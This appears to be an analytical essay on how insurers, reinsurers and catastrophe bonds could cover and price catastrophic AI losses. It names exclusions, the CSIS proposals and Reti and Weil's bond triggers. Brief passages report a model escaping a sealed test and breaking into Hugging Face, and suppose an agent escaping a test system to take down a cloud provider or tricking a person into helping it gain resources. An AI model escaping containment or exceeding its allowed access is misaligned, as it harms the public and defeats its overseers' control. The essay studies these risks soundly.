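Insurers can avoid many of the largest AI losses with exclusions they already use. Standard American liability policies have long excluded war and most nuclear accidents. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of infrastructure outside the customer's control, such as the power grid or the main networks of the internet. Insurers wrote these exclusions because such events harm many customers at once.

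An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could trigger two exclusions. Cyber insurers would not cover the income businesses lost in the blackout, because their policies exclude the failure of a public utility. If a foreign government was behind the attack, the frontier developer's own insurers could argue that it was an act of war. In 2022 Lloyd's told its members to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, as an attack on a power grid could. The requirement applied to policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023.

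The war exclusion is less reliable when the wording is old, and an insurer can spend years not knowing whether it has excluded a catastrophe. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Some of the insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. CSIS reports that the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

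An exclusion reduces an insurer's financial incentive to prevent accidents even if a court might not enforce it. In the earlier example with a $2 billion policy limit, a precaution that halved the 0.1% annual chance of a $500 billion accident saved insurers $1 million a year. If they thought an exclusion had a 50% chance of holding up in court, the saving would be $500,000. If they were certain it would hold up, they would save nothing and would have no financial reason to ask about the precaution.

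### What exclusions do to insurers' influence

Excluding AI risks may keep insurers from learning about them. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An insurer that covered such break-ins would want to know how every developer contains its models during testing. But Verisk had confirmed 11 days earlier that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Existing cyber policies might not cover what a rogue agent does either, if they define "user" as an employee or contractor. CSIS cites advice to companies' security chiefs to check that definition.

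Excluding a loss can still make a customer more careful, because the customer must now pay for that loss. Suppose the manufacturer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $20 million fire next door and could halve it by spending $50,000 on an independent temperature cut-off. With no cover, the cut-off saves it an expected $100,000 a year and is worth buying. With full cover, the cut-off is worth buying only if the insurer requires it or lowers the premium enough. But if the manufacturer has only $2 million in assets, it can't lose more than that to the neighbour, so the cut-off is worth only $10,000 a year to it. Exclusions are therefore less effective on small firms, which most need an insurer's advice, than on customers rich enough to pay for their losses.

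CSIS predicts a stronger effect, because a business that cannot insure an activity may have to give it up. Customers often demand proof of insurance from suppliers, but the usual certificate lists policies and limits and rarely mentions exclusions, so many customers would not notice that AI cover had gone. Building contractors show little sign of giving up AI. In a survey Rosanes cites, 38% reported that AI had a measurable effect on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025.

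The manufacturer's exclusion affects the frontier developer only indirectly. The manufacturer could respond by demanding that the developer promise to pay for accidents, or by switching to a developer with a safer model. But OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says Anthropic's terms are comparable. If the manufacturer had bought the model directly for $600,000 a year, it could recover at most 3% of the $20 million. Even large companies report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from.

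Exclusions could put more pressure on developers through the courts. The neighbour never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the limit in them would not normally stop it from suing the developer. If the manufacturer has little money and its insurer refuses to pay, the neighbour has good reason to look for a richer defendant. The suit would succeed only if a court held the developer responsible for what a customer's agent did, and the law on that is still largely unsettled. If courts often held developers responsible, the developer's own insurers would have to take the risk of factory fires into account.

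### Separate AI policies

Defenders of exclusions say they are a step towards better insurance, because few customers will pay extra for AI cover that their ordinary policy already includes. Once that cover is excluded, customers have a reason to buy it separately, and the new insurer can set a proper price and its own safety conditions. Lam adds that without exclusions, some underwriters might refuse to insure the customer at all. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers are already paying some claims and a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risk.

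The market for explicit AI cover is small. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed target, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla AI covers errors, poor performance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires certification against its AIUC-1 standard, with outside tests every quarter. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026.

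AIUC's policy comes closest to the arrangement advocates want, because customers must pass a safety test to get cover and keep passing tests afterwards. But AI exclusions don't force other insurers to do the same. Testudo, which covers lawsuits over generative AI, planned to sell its policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big I. If busy customers prefer the insurer that asks the fewest questions, separate AI insurance could grow quickly without making AI much safer. CSIS accepts that roughly this happened with cyber insurance, where insurers competed on price and breadth of cover.

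The new policies are also mostly for businesses that use AI. Testudo at first planned to turn away all developers, reasoning that traditional technology policies cover them. A frontier developer would have little use for a $50 million policy, since OpenAI reportedly already has six times as much cover. Halving the chance of the $500 billion accident would save an insurer with $50 million at stake $25,000 a year on average, which would barely pay for a few weeks of a specialist's time. Limits could rise as insurers gain experience, but only as far as reinsurers will support them.

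Some customers may be unable to replace the AI cover they lose to exclusions. Trades Coverage found no separate policy from ordinary state-regulated insurers that would restore it for contractors. By contrast, customers could already buy cyber insurance when ISO removed cyber losses from general liability policies.

### The CSIS proposals

CSIS wants governments to speed up the move from excluding AI risks to covering them separately. Gregory Allen wrote its September 2026 paper with funding from Fathom, a non-profit that developed one of the four ideas the paper recommends.

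The cheapest proposal is a national database of AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and would get some legal protection in return. They would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The database would help underwriters most with routine losses. For catastrophes, the useful reports would be of near misses inside frontier developers, such as the escape into Hugging Face. Illinois already requires those developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

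CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad exclusions should be, identify the gaps in cover they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. It concedes that a deadline would lead to some new exclusions, as the Lloyd's order did. But customers would at least know before an accident whether their policies covered AI. Regulators could use these steps to press for narrower wording without a law that bans exclusions or makes cover compulsory.

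The third proposal is for Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses now and activate it later. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry-financed fund, and finally the government. CSIS's illustrative figures, taken from the AIUC report, are about $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions for the fund. With only $500 million at stake, insurers would have little reason to prevent a $500 billion accident, so most of any new incentive would have to come from the fund.

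Fathom proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut will start a voluntary pilot in July 2027 with up to five of these verifiers. A draft federal bill would require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a verifier and undergo a review every six months. The reviews would give underwriters information they can't easily get themselves. But an Ohio bill would also make it much harder to sue over a harm that a verifier had checked for, so the developer's insurer would have less at stake in preventing that harm.

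Weil objects that developers would shop for lenient auditors. CSIS responds by pointing to the licences and to rules that bar verifiers from owning shares in the companies they check. It adds that an insurer relying on a verifier "still has its own money behind the policy", and so has a reason to notice bad work. That is a fair answer for losses the policy covers, but an insurer that has excluded a catastrophe has no money at stake in the verifier's judgment of that risk, so only the licensing authority would have a reason to check it.

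## How much loss insurers and reinsurers can absorb

An insurer willing to cover AI still has to decide how much it can afford to lose. It usually passes part of the loss to other companies, many of which never deal with the developer.

### Who pays as a loss grows

Suppose the imaginary developer with $300 million of cover owes $500 billion after an attack on a power grid. It pays its $10 million deductible, and Insurers A, B and C owe their full limits. All three have bought reinsurance, which comes in two main forms. Under a treaty, a reinsurer covers an agreed part of a whole category of an insurer's policies, such as all its technology liability business, without reviewing each customer. Facultative reinsurance covers a single policy, and the reinsurer decides whether to accept that policy, usually based on documents from the insurer and its broker. Reinsurers also buy their own cover,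 called retrocession, from other reinsurers and investors.

If the three insurers pass on $190 million of their $300 million, and their reinsurers pass on $40 million of that, the loss divides like this:

| Who pays | Amount | Contact with the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer (deductible) | $10 million | |
| Insurer A | $20 million | Close: it negotiates the main wording, asks the questions and handles claims |
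| Insurers B and C | $90 million | Some: they rely largely on the broker's documents and A's wording |
| Reinsurers | $150 million | Little under facultative cover, usually none under a treaty |
| Sellers of retrocession | $40 million | None |
| The developer again, then its victims | $499.69 billion | |

Insurer A knows the developer best but pays only 7% of the insured loss. Reinsurers and the companies that back them pay 63%, and those that cover the developer through a treaty may not know its name. Reinsurers usually make an insurer keep part of every loss so that it has a reason to choose its customers carefully. But if A keeps only $20 million, it has little reason to hire specialists who could assess a frontier model. The reinsurers that would benefit most from such an assessment have no direct way to send specialists to the developer.

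### How much capital there is

Trout thinks no company can buy more than $20 billion of cover, and compares that ceiling with the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, which was about $1.1 trillion in 2023. An insurer's surplus is what it would have left after paying everything it expects to owe. The industry's total had grown to $1.27 trillion by the end of 2025, according to state regulators in the NAIC's *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report* (2026), and Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026) puts it at $1.30 trillion in mid-2026.

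Reinsurers worldwide had a record $688 billion of capital at the same date, according to Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026). Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1’26 to record $147bn* divides this into $541 billion from traditional reinsurers and $147 billion from outside investors, such as buyers of catastrophe bonds. The broker Aon, which counts capital differently, put the total at $790 billion for the end of March, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026). Adding either figure to the American surplus would count some money twice, because Verisk's total includes reinsurers based in the United States.

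The power-grid attack's $500 billion loss would equal 38% of the American surplus, or 73% of the reinsurance capital that Gallagher Re counts, so in theory the industry could pay for it. The most expensive insured disaster so far, Hurricane Katrina in 2005, cost insurers only roughly $100 billion in today's prices. The California wildfires of 2025 cost them about $40 billion, according to S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*. Verisk models an average insured loss of $171 billion a year from all natural catastrophes worldwide, so the attack would cost about as much as three average years.

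### Scenarios for a systemic cyberattack

Insurers have no loss records for a cyberattack that harms much of an economy at once, so they use scenarios. Trout collected the published estimates, including these:

| Year of estimate | What it measures | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Economic damage in the US over five years | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Once-in-100-years loss to financial companies worldwide | $270–350 billion |
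| 2019 | Insured losses in the US | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | Economic damage in the US over five years | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | Once-in-250-years insured loss in the US | $30 billion |

The two estimates from 2023 describe different events, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much of the damage insurers would cover. The insured loss in one is less than 3% of the economic damage in the other. Insurers could pay $30 billion without much trouble, since the California wildfires cost them more. But the insured loss is this small partly because policy limits and exclusions leave most of the damage uninsured.

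Trout thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once they all measure the same thing. That is still a wide margin for an insurer. If the true insured loss were $300 billion instead of $30 billion, it would use up 23% of the American surplus. Industry insiders also disagree about whether premiums already account for the worst cyberattacks. The newest of these estimates dates from 2023, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work.

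### Why most of the capital is unavailable

The industry's surplus already backs every other policy, so any of it spent on an AI disaster can't pay for hurricanes, car crashes and factory fires. Trout roughly estimates how much cover insurers have promised. American insurers collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums, and if the average premium is 2% to 3% of the cover it buys, the total is $30 trillion to $45 trillion. That is 27 to 41 times the 2023 surplus, well above the factor of ten that Trout guesses elsewhere in the same paper.

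The surplus also belongs to many separate companies. If the three insurers in the tower have paid their limits, no one can require a fourth insurer to contribute, however much surplus it has.

Each company must also keep much of its surplus in reserve. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and American regulators can take control of an insurer whose capital falls too low. An insurer also needs enough capital to keep a strong rating from the rating agencies, because many business customers will not buy from one with a weak rating.

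An insurer with $40 billion of assets that expects to pay $30 billion in claims has a surplus of $10 billion. If it needs $6 billion to satisfy its regulator and keep its rating, it can afford to lose $4 billion. A prudent insurer would not stake all of that on one new and poorly understood risk. If it were willing to lose a tenth of that $4 billion, it could sell $400 million of AI cover, which is 4% of its surplus.

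If every American insurer did the same, they could offer $52 billion in total, about a tenth of what the power-grid attack would cost. Most would never take part, because they insure cars, homes and workplace injuries and know nothing about AI companies. Trout's ceiling of $20 billion therefore looks generous, at least for this risk. Insurers would also have to divide their capacity among all the frontier developers if one cause could harm several at once. For example, a flaw in widely used software might let thieves steal models from five developers in the same week. Even the full $52 billion would then provide about $10 billion per developer.

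An AI disaster could also shrink the surplus just when insurers needed it. If the insurer in the example kept a quarter of its assets in shares and share prices fell by 40%, it would lose $4 billion. Its surplus would drop to the $6 billion minimum, and it could not safely pay any AI claims. A 40% fall would be a severe crash, but AI companies and their suppliers now make up a large part of the stock market. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that natural disasters, by contrast, have little connection to financial markets. Part of the recent growth in surplus depends on the same markets. The NAIC attributes the 2025 increase to profits and to unrealised gains, which are rises in the price of investments that insurers have not yet sold.

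### What frontier developers can buy

The insurers Trout spoke to would offer far less than $20 billion. Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover would be available, with supply running out at around $500 million, assuming a law requires developers to buy it. Other insurers would refuse, charge more than 10% or add so many exclusions that the policy would be worth little.

Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the limit for ordinary professional liability cover, or $0.9 million to $9 million for the same limit. The higher price is still trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but a frontier developer can't easily get a larger limit. Trout expects supply to run out at $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion policy in the earlier examples.

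Reports about OpenAI broadly fit these figures. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the company had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the amount was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI could cost. The report is more than a year old, and it does not show that OpenAI's policies would pay for a catastrophe. They may mostly cover copyright claims and bad advice, with the usual exclusions for war and infrastructure failures. If so, the $300 million figure overstates the supply of catastrophic cover.

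Anthropic is paying more for some of its cover. Sellers reports that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising.

All this happened while insurers and reinsurers had more capital than ever, so a general lack of money can't explain why AI cover is scarce. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers could not afford to pay if an AI provider's mistake became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan to Use Investor Funds to Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*). Aon makes money by arranging insurance and would gain from a bigger market, so its pessimism is more convincing than that of an insurer, which might exaggerate the danger to justify a higher price.

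AIUC's July report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is more optimistic. It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperated on collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes and setting standards. But that forecast is mainly about AI agents in business. For biological weapons, infrastructure collapse and loss of control, even this report proposes going beyond ordinary insurance to catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual owned by developers.

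OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, possibly through a captive, which is an insurer that its parent company owns and funds. A captive brings in no outside money on its own, but Trout notes that captives can buy cover directly from reinsurers. A reinsurer would then deal with the developer without a primary insurer in between, and could ask its own questions about safety.

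### Reinsurers as possible enforcers

A few large reinsurers back many competing insurers. If they all refused to back any policy for a developer that had not met certain safety conditions, the developer could not avoid those conditions by switching insurers. Reinsurers also have more to lose than the developer's own insurers, because an attack on the power grid would also bring them claims from hospitals, factories and shops.

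Suppose the $500 billion attack caused $30 billion of insured losses of all kinds. The reinsurers in S&P Global's sample have budgeted $21 billion for natural catastrophes in 2026, about a fifth of the $105 billion expected across the industry. If they bore the same share of the attack's insured losses, they would pay $6 billion. Halving the attack's 0.1% annual chance would then save them an average of $3 million a year, three times what insurers would save if the developer's own policy had a $2 billion limit. The reinsurers' share might be higher, because insurers tend to pass on more of their cyber risk than of their storm risk. If the reinsurers bore half the insured losses, they would save an average of $7.5 million a year.

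The safety measure in the earlier example, which worked only against the largest accident, cost $5 million a year. It would save reinsurers as a group $7.5 million, which would give them a reason to require it, although society would gain $250 million. A single reinsurer with a tenth of the group's losses would save only $750,000, less than the measure costs. It could make the developer pay for the measure, but it would have to pay for checks itself and might lose the business to a competitor.

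Insurers and reinsurers face legal risks when they act together. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court let a group of states proceed with parts of a lawsuit that accused insurers and London reinsurers of conspiring to narrow standard liability cover. The states alleged that some reinsurers had refused to reinsure policies with broader terms. The case suggests that reinsurers can pressure insurers to change the wording of their policies, but the aim in this case was to pay fewer claims rather than to improve safety.

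Reinsurers currently have little power to impose conditions on insurers. At the mid-2026 renewals, prices for American property catastrophe treaties fell by 15% to 25%, and prices for facultative property cover fell by 20% to 40%, according to Risk & Insurance. *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* (Green, 2026) reports that they face further cuts at the January renewals. These are property prices, but reinsurers are competing for liability business too. Reinsurance News describes a strong appetite for it and quotes an Aon executive as saying that insurers have "more options than they have had in years". If a reinsurer demanded inspections of an insurer's AI customers, the insurer could probably find another reinsurer that did not.

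Trout expects insurers to do less to prevent losses in a "soft" market like this one, and to have more money and leverage for prevention in a "hard" market, when capital is scarce and prices are high. The same should apply to reinsurers. But a hard market often follows a disaster, when reinsurers are least willing to take unfamiliar risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they largely stopped covering terrorism in the United States, so insurers had to carry the risk alone or exclude it. Reinsurers may therefore be most eager to cover AI in a soft market, when they have the least power to set conditions.

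Withdrawing also takes much less work than enforcing. Reinsurers need only agree on a clause to exclude a loss, but to require good security they would have to agree on a standard, send inspectors and check again whenever the developer trained a new model. When Lloyd's imposed a common rule on state-backed cyberattacks in 2022, it told insurers to exclude the losses, not to check customers' defences.

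Reinsurers have said little in public about whether this autumn's rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks has changed their plans. The best indication of what they are doing comes from Allphins, a company that helps them track their exposure. In Intelligent Insurer's *Hidden accumulation is reshaping casualty and cyber underwriting* (2026), Joseph Harrison of Allphins said in October that reinsurers increasingly want to know how a new treaty would add to their existing risks before they sign it. Allphins has an interest in saying so, but Harrison also described a real difficulty. Searching treaties for a company's name will not show a reinsurer that 200 differently named companies would suffer from the same failure.

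With AI, the hidden link between insured customers' losses would often be a shared model. CSIS points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use, and reinsurers, one step further away, know even less. Reinsurers could ask insurers to record each customer's AI supplier, much as they already ask for the location of insured buildings. That would help them estimate how much one developer's failure could cost, but not how likely it was. A reinsurer that found it was too exposed to one model could take a smaller share of the next treaty without asking the developer to change anything.

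## Catastrophe bonds for AI losses

Outside investors supply part of the world's reinsurance capital, some of it through catastrophe bonds. Buyers lose money if a defined disaster occurs, and earn a high yield for taking that risk. In January 2026 Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that frontier developers sell catastrophe bonds themselves, which would give them cover without an insurer.

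### How a catastrophe bond works

In November 2023, the insurer AXIS sold one of the first catastrophe bonds for cyber losses through Long Walk Re, a special purpose vehicle, which is a separate company with no other business. AXIS was the sponsor, the company that wants protection. Investors paid $75 million for the bond, according to the Geneva Association. Long Walk Re held that money as collateral in case of a disaster, in a money market fund that buys US Treasury securities, so AXIS did not have to trust the investors to pay later.

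Insurance Journal reported that investors were due whatever the fund earned plus 9.75% a year. The extra 9.75%, about $7.3 million a year, is the coupon, and it works like an insurance premium for the sponsor.

The trigger is the event that releases the collateral. AXIS chose an indemnity trigger, which depends on the sponsor's own losses, in this case its losses from a single cyber event. If those losses passed an agreed amount within two years, the vehicle would pay AXIS out of the collateral. Otherwise the investors would get their $75 million back. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, notes that when a catastrophe bond pays out, investors most often lose their entire investment.

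Holding the full amount in advance makes the cover reliable but expensive. The insurer with 100 unrelated risks in the earlier example needed only $50 million of capital for each $1 billion layer, while a bond needs the whole $1 billion. This difference matters less for AI, because an insurer gets little diversification from covering a few developers with similar models.

### The market and its cyber bonds

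Catastrophe bonds worth $67.6 billion were outstanding in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, which include catastrophe bonds.) Sponsors had issued $22 billion of bonds since January, compared with the record $25.6 billion that Reinsurance News gives for all of 2025.

Nearly all of this money covers storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters. By Artemis' count, tradable bonds for all other risks, including cyberattacks and terrorism, raised just over $1.1 billion in 2025, up from $675 million in 2024.

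Cyber bonds are the closest thing to an AI bond that investors have bought. Beazley, a specialist insurer, raised $71.5 million through three small private deals in 2023. At the end of that year, AXIS, Chubb and Beazley sold larger bonds of $75 million to $150 million each. In December 2025 Beazley added a $300 million bond, which took its total to $670 million (Gallin (2025), in *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*). The market has grown, but the largest sponsor took almost three years to reach a sum that would cover 0.7% of a $100 billion loss.

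Growth then stalled for most of 2026. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reported in September that the year's only cyber bond was Hannover Re's renewal of a bond covering cloud outages. Brittany Baker of the cyber-loss modelling company CyberCube said investors wanted more bonds than sponsors were offering, because sponsors could buy ordinary reinsurance cheaply. Beazley returned to the market in late November, seeking at least another $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). Frontier developers have more reason than Beazley to try the bond market, because catastrophic AI cover is still hard to buy even though reinsurance is cheap.

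Some of these investors may already carry AI risk. If criminals used an AI model in an attack that cost Beazley enough, its bonds could pay out, unless their terms exclude such attacks. In July the investment manager Man Group said existing cyber bonds should be fairly well insulated from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, and similar models (Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*). It reasoned that these bonds pay only when a single event causes very large losses. That protects investors from a steady rise in ordinary attacks but not from one enormous attack, which is what a frontier developer would want to cover.

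### Reti and Weil's numbers

Under the proposal, each developer would pay a coupon consisting of a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its rating on an independent safety index. Regulators could make the bonds compulsory. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk and might find customers in such a market.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year. Investors want far more than that to take the risk, so the coupon adds the expected loss multiplied by a "risk multiple", which they put at 4 to 6:

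coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil suppose that five developers could each afford about $10 million a year. Dividing the $50 million total by 14% gives $357 million of collateral, and dividing it by 10% gives $500 million. They round this to a range of $350 million to $500 million and expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula may count the expected loss twice. Catastrophe bond investors usually define the multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss. On that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 gives a coupon of only 8% to 12%, and the same $50 million would support about $420 million to $625 million. The assumed expected loss of 2% matters more than the definition. If investors thought the expected loss was 5%, the original formula would give a coupon of 25% to 35%, and $50 million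 would support no more than $200 million. There is no claims record to show which estimate of the expected loss is better.

At the proposed coupon, the bonds would do little to pay for a $100 billion loss:

| Collateral | Share of a $100 billion loss | Yearly cost at 10% to 14% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $350 million | 0.35% | $35–49 million |
| $500 million | 0.5% | $50–70 million |
| $3 billion | 3% | $300–420 million |
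| $5 billion | 5% | $500–700 million |
| $100 billion | 100% | $10–14 billion |

Even the $5 billion market would leave 95% of the loss unpaid, though developers have the money to cover more. Reti and Weil chose $10 million because developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety, and some could pay far more. A fifth of the cost in the last row would be at most $2.8 billion a year, or 4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Finding buyers for the bonds would be harder, because $100 billion is more than all the catastrophe bonds in the world are worth. Even $3 billion is nearly three times what tradable bonds for all non-natural disasters raised in 2025.

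Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or suspected the developer of hiding something. The reinsurers that Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to refuse cover at any price when they suspected that something was being hidden.

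### What would release the money

Suppose an AI agent running on Developer A's model escapes from a customer's test system and shuts down a large cloud provider for three days. Hospitals, shops and banks together lose $100 billion. Before the outage, Developer A had sponsored a $500 million bond with one of the three triggers that Reti and Weil discuss.

| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on safety |
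| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A court orders A to pay more than $1 billion | Years | High: pays only if A is liable | Tied to A's own conduct, but the consequences come late |
| The cloud service is down for more than 48 hours | Weeks | Low: also pays if a flood caused the outage | Depends on whether A can influence the thing measured |
| AI losses across the industry pass $20 billion in a year | Months or longer | Medium: no need to prove whose model it was | Weak: other developers share the cost of A's mistake |

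The cyber bonds of 2023 lasted only two years, so a verdict could easily arrive after a similar bond had expired. The contract would have to hold investors' money until the lawsuits ended. It would also need a rule for settlements. If only a verdict triggered a payout, A would have a reason to fight a case that it should settle. If settlements also triggered one, A could be generous with the investors' money, so they would want a say in the terms.

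Triggers based on measured events avoid this delay, but few AI disasters are as easy to measure as an outage. Baker told Artemis that outages were the only clear use for such triggers in cyber bonds, because the two sides have no agreed way of reporting malware or widespread data loss. If the agent had copied every bank's customer records and left the cloud running, A's bond would pay nothing. Adding a condition that AI must have caused the outage would exclude outages caused by floods, but the two sides could again dispute the cause.

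Reti and Weil suggest measuring something closer to the developer, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help. This would give investors a direct interest in how A contains its models. But a commenter on the AI Frontiers article asked what would happen if the AI tricked a person into helping, or a person helped willingly. The evidence would also come largely from A's own records. The fixed $500 million payment might usefully encourage A to report an escape, but it could also exceed what A owed and leave A better off after an accident.

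With an industry-wide trigger, victims don't have to prove which model was responsible. Someone must still decide which losses AI caused, which could be contentious when a disaster has several causes, as in the factory fire. If five developers shared one bond, A would pay only part of the higher coupons that followed its mistake. Reti and Weil accept that this weakens the incentive and hope the safety index would make up for it.

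Reti and Weil think a combination of triggers may work best at first. A measured event would move the money into escrow, where neither side could touch it, and a court would later decide whether to release it. That solves the problem of the bond expiring too soon, but A's victims would wait as long as they would under the court trigger. They also say the most convincing test of any trigger would be an actual incident.

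### Who would judge the developers

The proposal relies on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices and controls. The better a developer's score, the lower its coupon would be. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating and would build it from the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI safety institute.

Catastrophe bonds have rewarded precautions before, though rarely. In February 2025 an association of North Carolina insurers priced a $600 million bond that encouraged taking measures before a disaster to reduce damage. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes it as the first bond of its kind after several failed attempts. A building's storm protection is much easier to verify than a developer's ability to control its models.

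Bondholders would do little of the checking. Unlike an insurer, a bond investor mostly decides whether to buy at the offered terms, then collects the coupon or resells the bond. Investors usually rely on a specialist's risk model, as they did with CyberCube's for the AXIS bond. They could demand better disclosure before buying, and Reti and Weil expect developers to publish risk data and accept outside audits to attract investors. After the sale, though, whoever ran the index would put most of the pressure on the developer.

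If developers paid for the index, they would favour a lenient one, as Weil warns about auditors. Investors would favour a strict one, because a worse score would bring them a higher coupon. A body that neither side paid or controlled would be more credible, but it would still have to score things that METR could not establish about Anthropic, even with privileged access. It would also need to rescore a developer with each new model, or the evidence used to price a three-year bond could be out of date before the bond matures.

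The surcharge might be too small to matter even if the index were accurate. If A sponsored a $100 million bond and its score could move the coupon between 10% and 14%, the best score would save A $4 million a year compared with the worst. On a $1 billion bond, which is A's share of the hoped-for $5 billion market, the difference would be $40 million a year. Both amounts are well below the $168 million that delaying a model by a month cost in the earlier example.

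Reti and Weil's formula gives a more encouraging but probably unrealistic answer. If better safety halved the expected loss to 1%, the formula would also halve the coupon, to between 5% and 7%, saving $50 million to $70 million a year on a $1 billion bond. But investors whose money is tied up want a decent return even when the danger is remote, so the coupon tends to be a higher multiple of the expected loss when that loss is small. In the earlier example of a fully funded $1 billion layer, halving a 1% chance of loss cut the price by less than 6%. The actual saving would probably lie between these two results, unless the index imposed a larger one.

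*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar bond for present-day AI. Its yield would depend on how investors judge an AI system's expected impact and predictability. This relies more on investors' judgment than a fixed surcharge does, but investors would still need someone to tell them how the system behaves.

An insurer could also sponsor the bond, as AXIS and Beazley did. It would sell cover to A, keep the first part of any loss and pass the rest to bondholders. The insurer would then have money at stake, a contract with A and a reason to inspect it. Its financial interest would be limited to the part of the loss it kept, but monitoring A would depend less on an index.

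### The claim about extinction

Reti and Weil write that the incentives would make even "worst-case, extinction-level scenarios" less likely. But the bond gives investors no more reason to care about extinction than about a $100 billion accident, because they lose the same $500 million in either case. Extinction would also leave nobody to enjoy the coupons they would have earned by avoiding it. Another reader of the article made a related point about the triggers, that after the worst catastrophes "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry".

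The claim therefore depends on how the index is weighted. If the index gave a lot of weight to whether a developer could detect and contain a model that acts against the developer's wishes, developers could pay less by doing work that also reduces the risk of extinction. But somebody would have to choose that weight for reasons other than investors' expected losses, because an index designed only to predict payouts might give more weight to defences against cloud outages.

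Disclosure is a more plausible way for the bonds to reduce extinction risk. Audits done for a bond might reveal a problem with a model's behaviour that staff, regulators or rivals would then act on, whatever the coupon. Governments could require the same audits without a bond, so the bond only adds a reason for developers to accept them voluntarily, and $10 million a year is not a very strong one. The bonds could make extinction slightly less likely, but the proposal doesn't show that the effect would be large.

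### Why AI bonds diversify less

Many investors buy catastrophe bonds because hurricanes do not depend on the stock market. Suppose a pension fund owns $300 million of AI-related shares and $10 million of hurricane bonds. If a hurricane wipes out the bonds, the fund loses $10 million and its shares are probably unaffected. If it owns AI bonds instead, the accident that wipes them out might also cut the value of its shares by 40%, for a total loss of $130 million. Even if both bonds were equally likely to be wiped out, investors would want a higher coupon from the AI bond because it could lose its value just as their shares fell.

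Investors have already raised this worry about data centres. At an industry conference in Miami, a speaker said that a big outage could reduce the value of a technology company's debt and shares along with the bond, and then "the whole diversification play of non-correlation of ILS [insurance-linked securities] goes away" (Artemis' *Investors show huge interest in data centre risk*).

Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. An investor with $10 million in an AI bond could borrow $25 million of AI-related shares and sell them, planning to buy them back later. If an accident cut their price by 40%, the investor would make $10 million, offsetting the whole loss on the bond. But if no accident happened and the shares rose 20% in a year, the investor would lose $5 million on them, about four times the $1.2 million earned from a 12% coupon. Options that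 pay out if the shares fall would limit that loss, but the investor would have to pay for them out of the coupon.

Hedging would help some hedge funds buy the bonds, but it transfers the loss on the shares to other people without reducing it. It would also weaken investors' interest in safety, because an investor who breaks even after a disaster has little reason to study the developer's precautions or press for better ones.

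### Attempts so far

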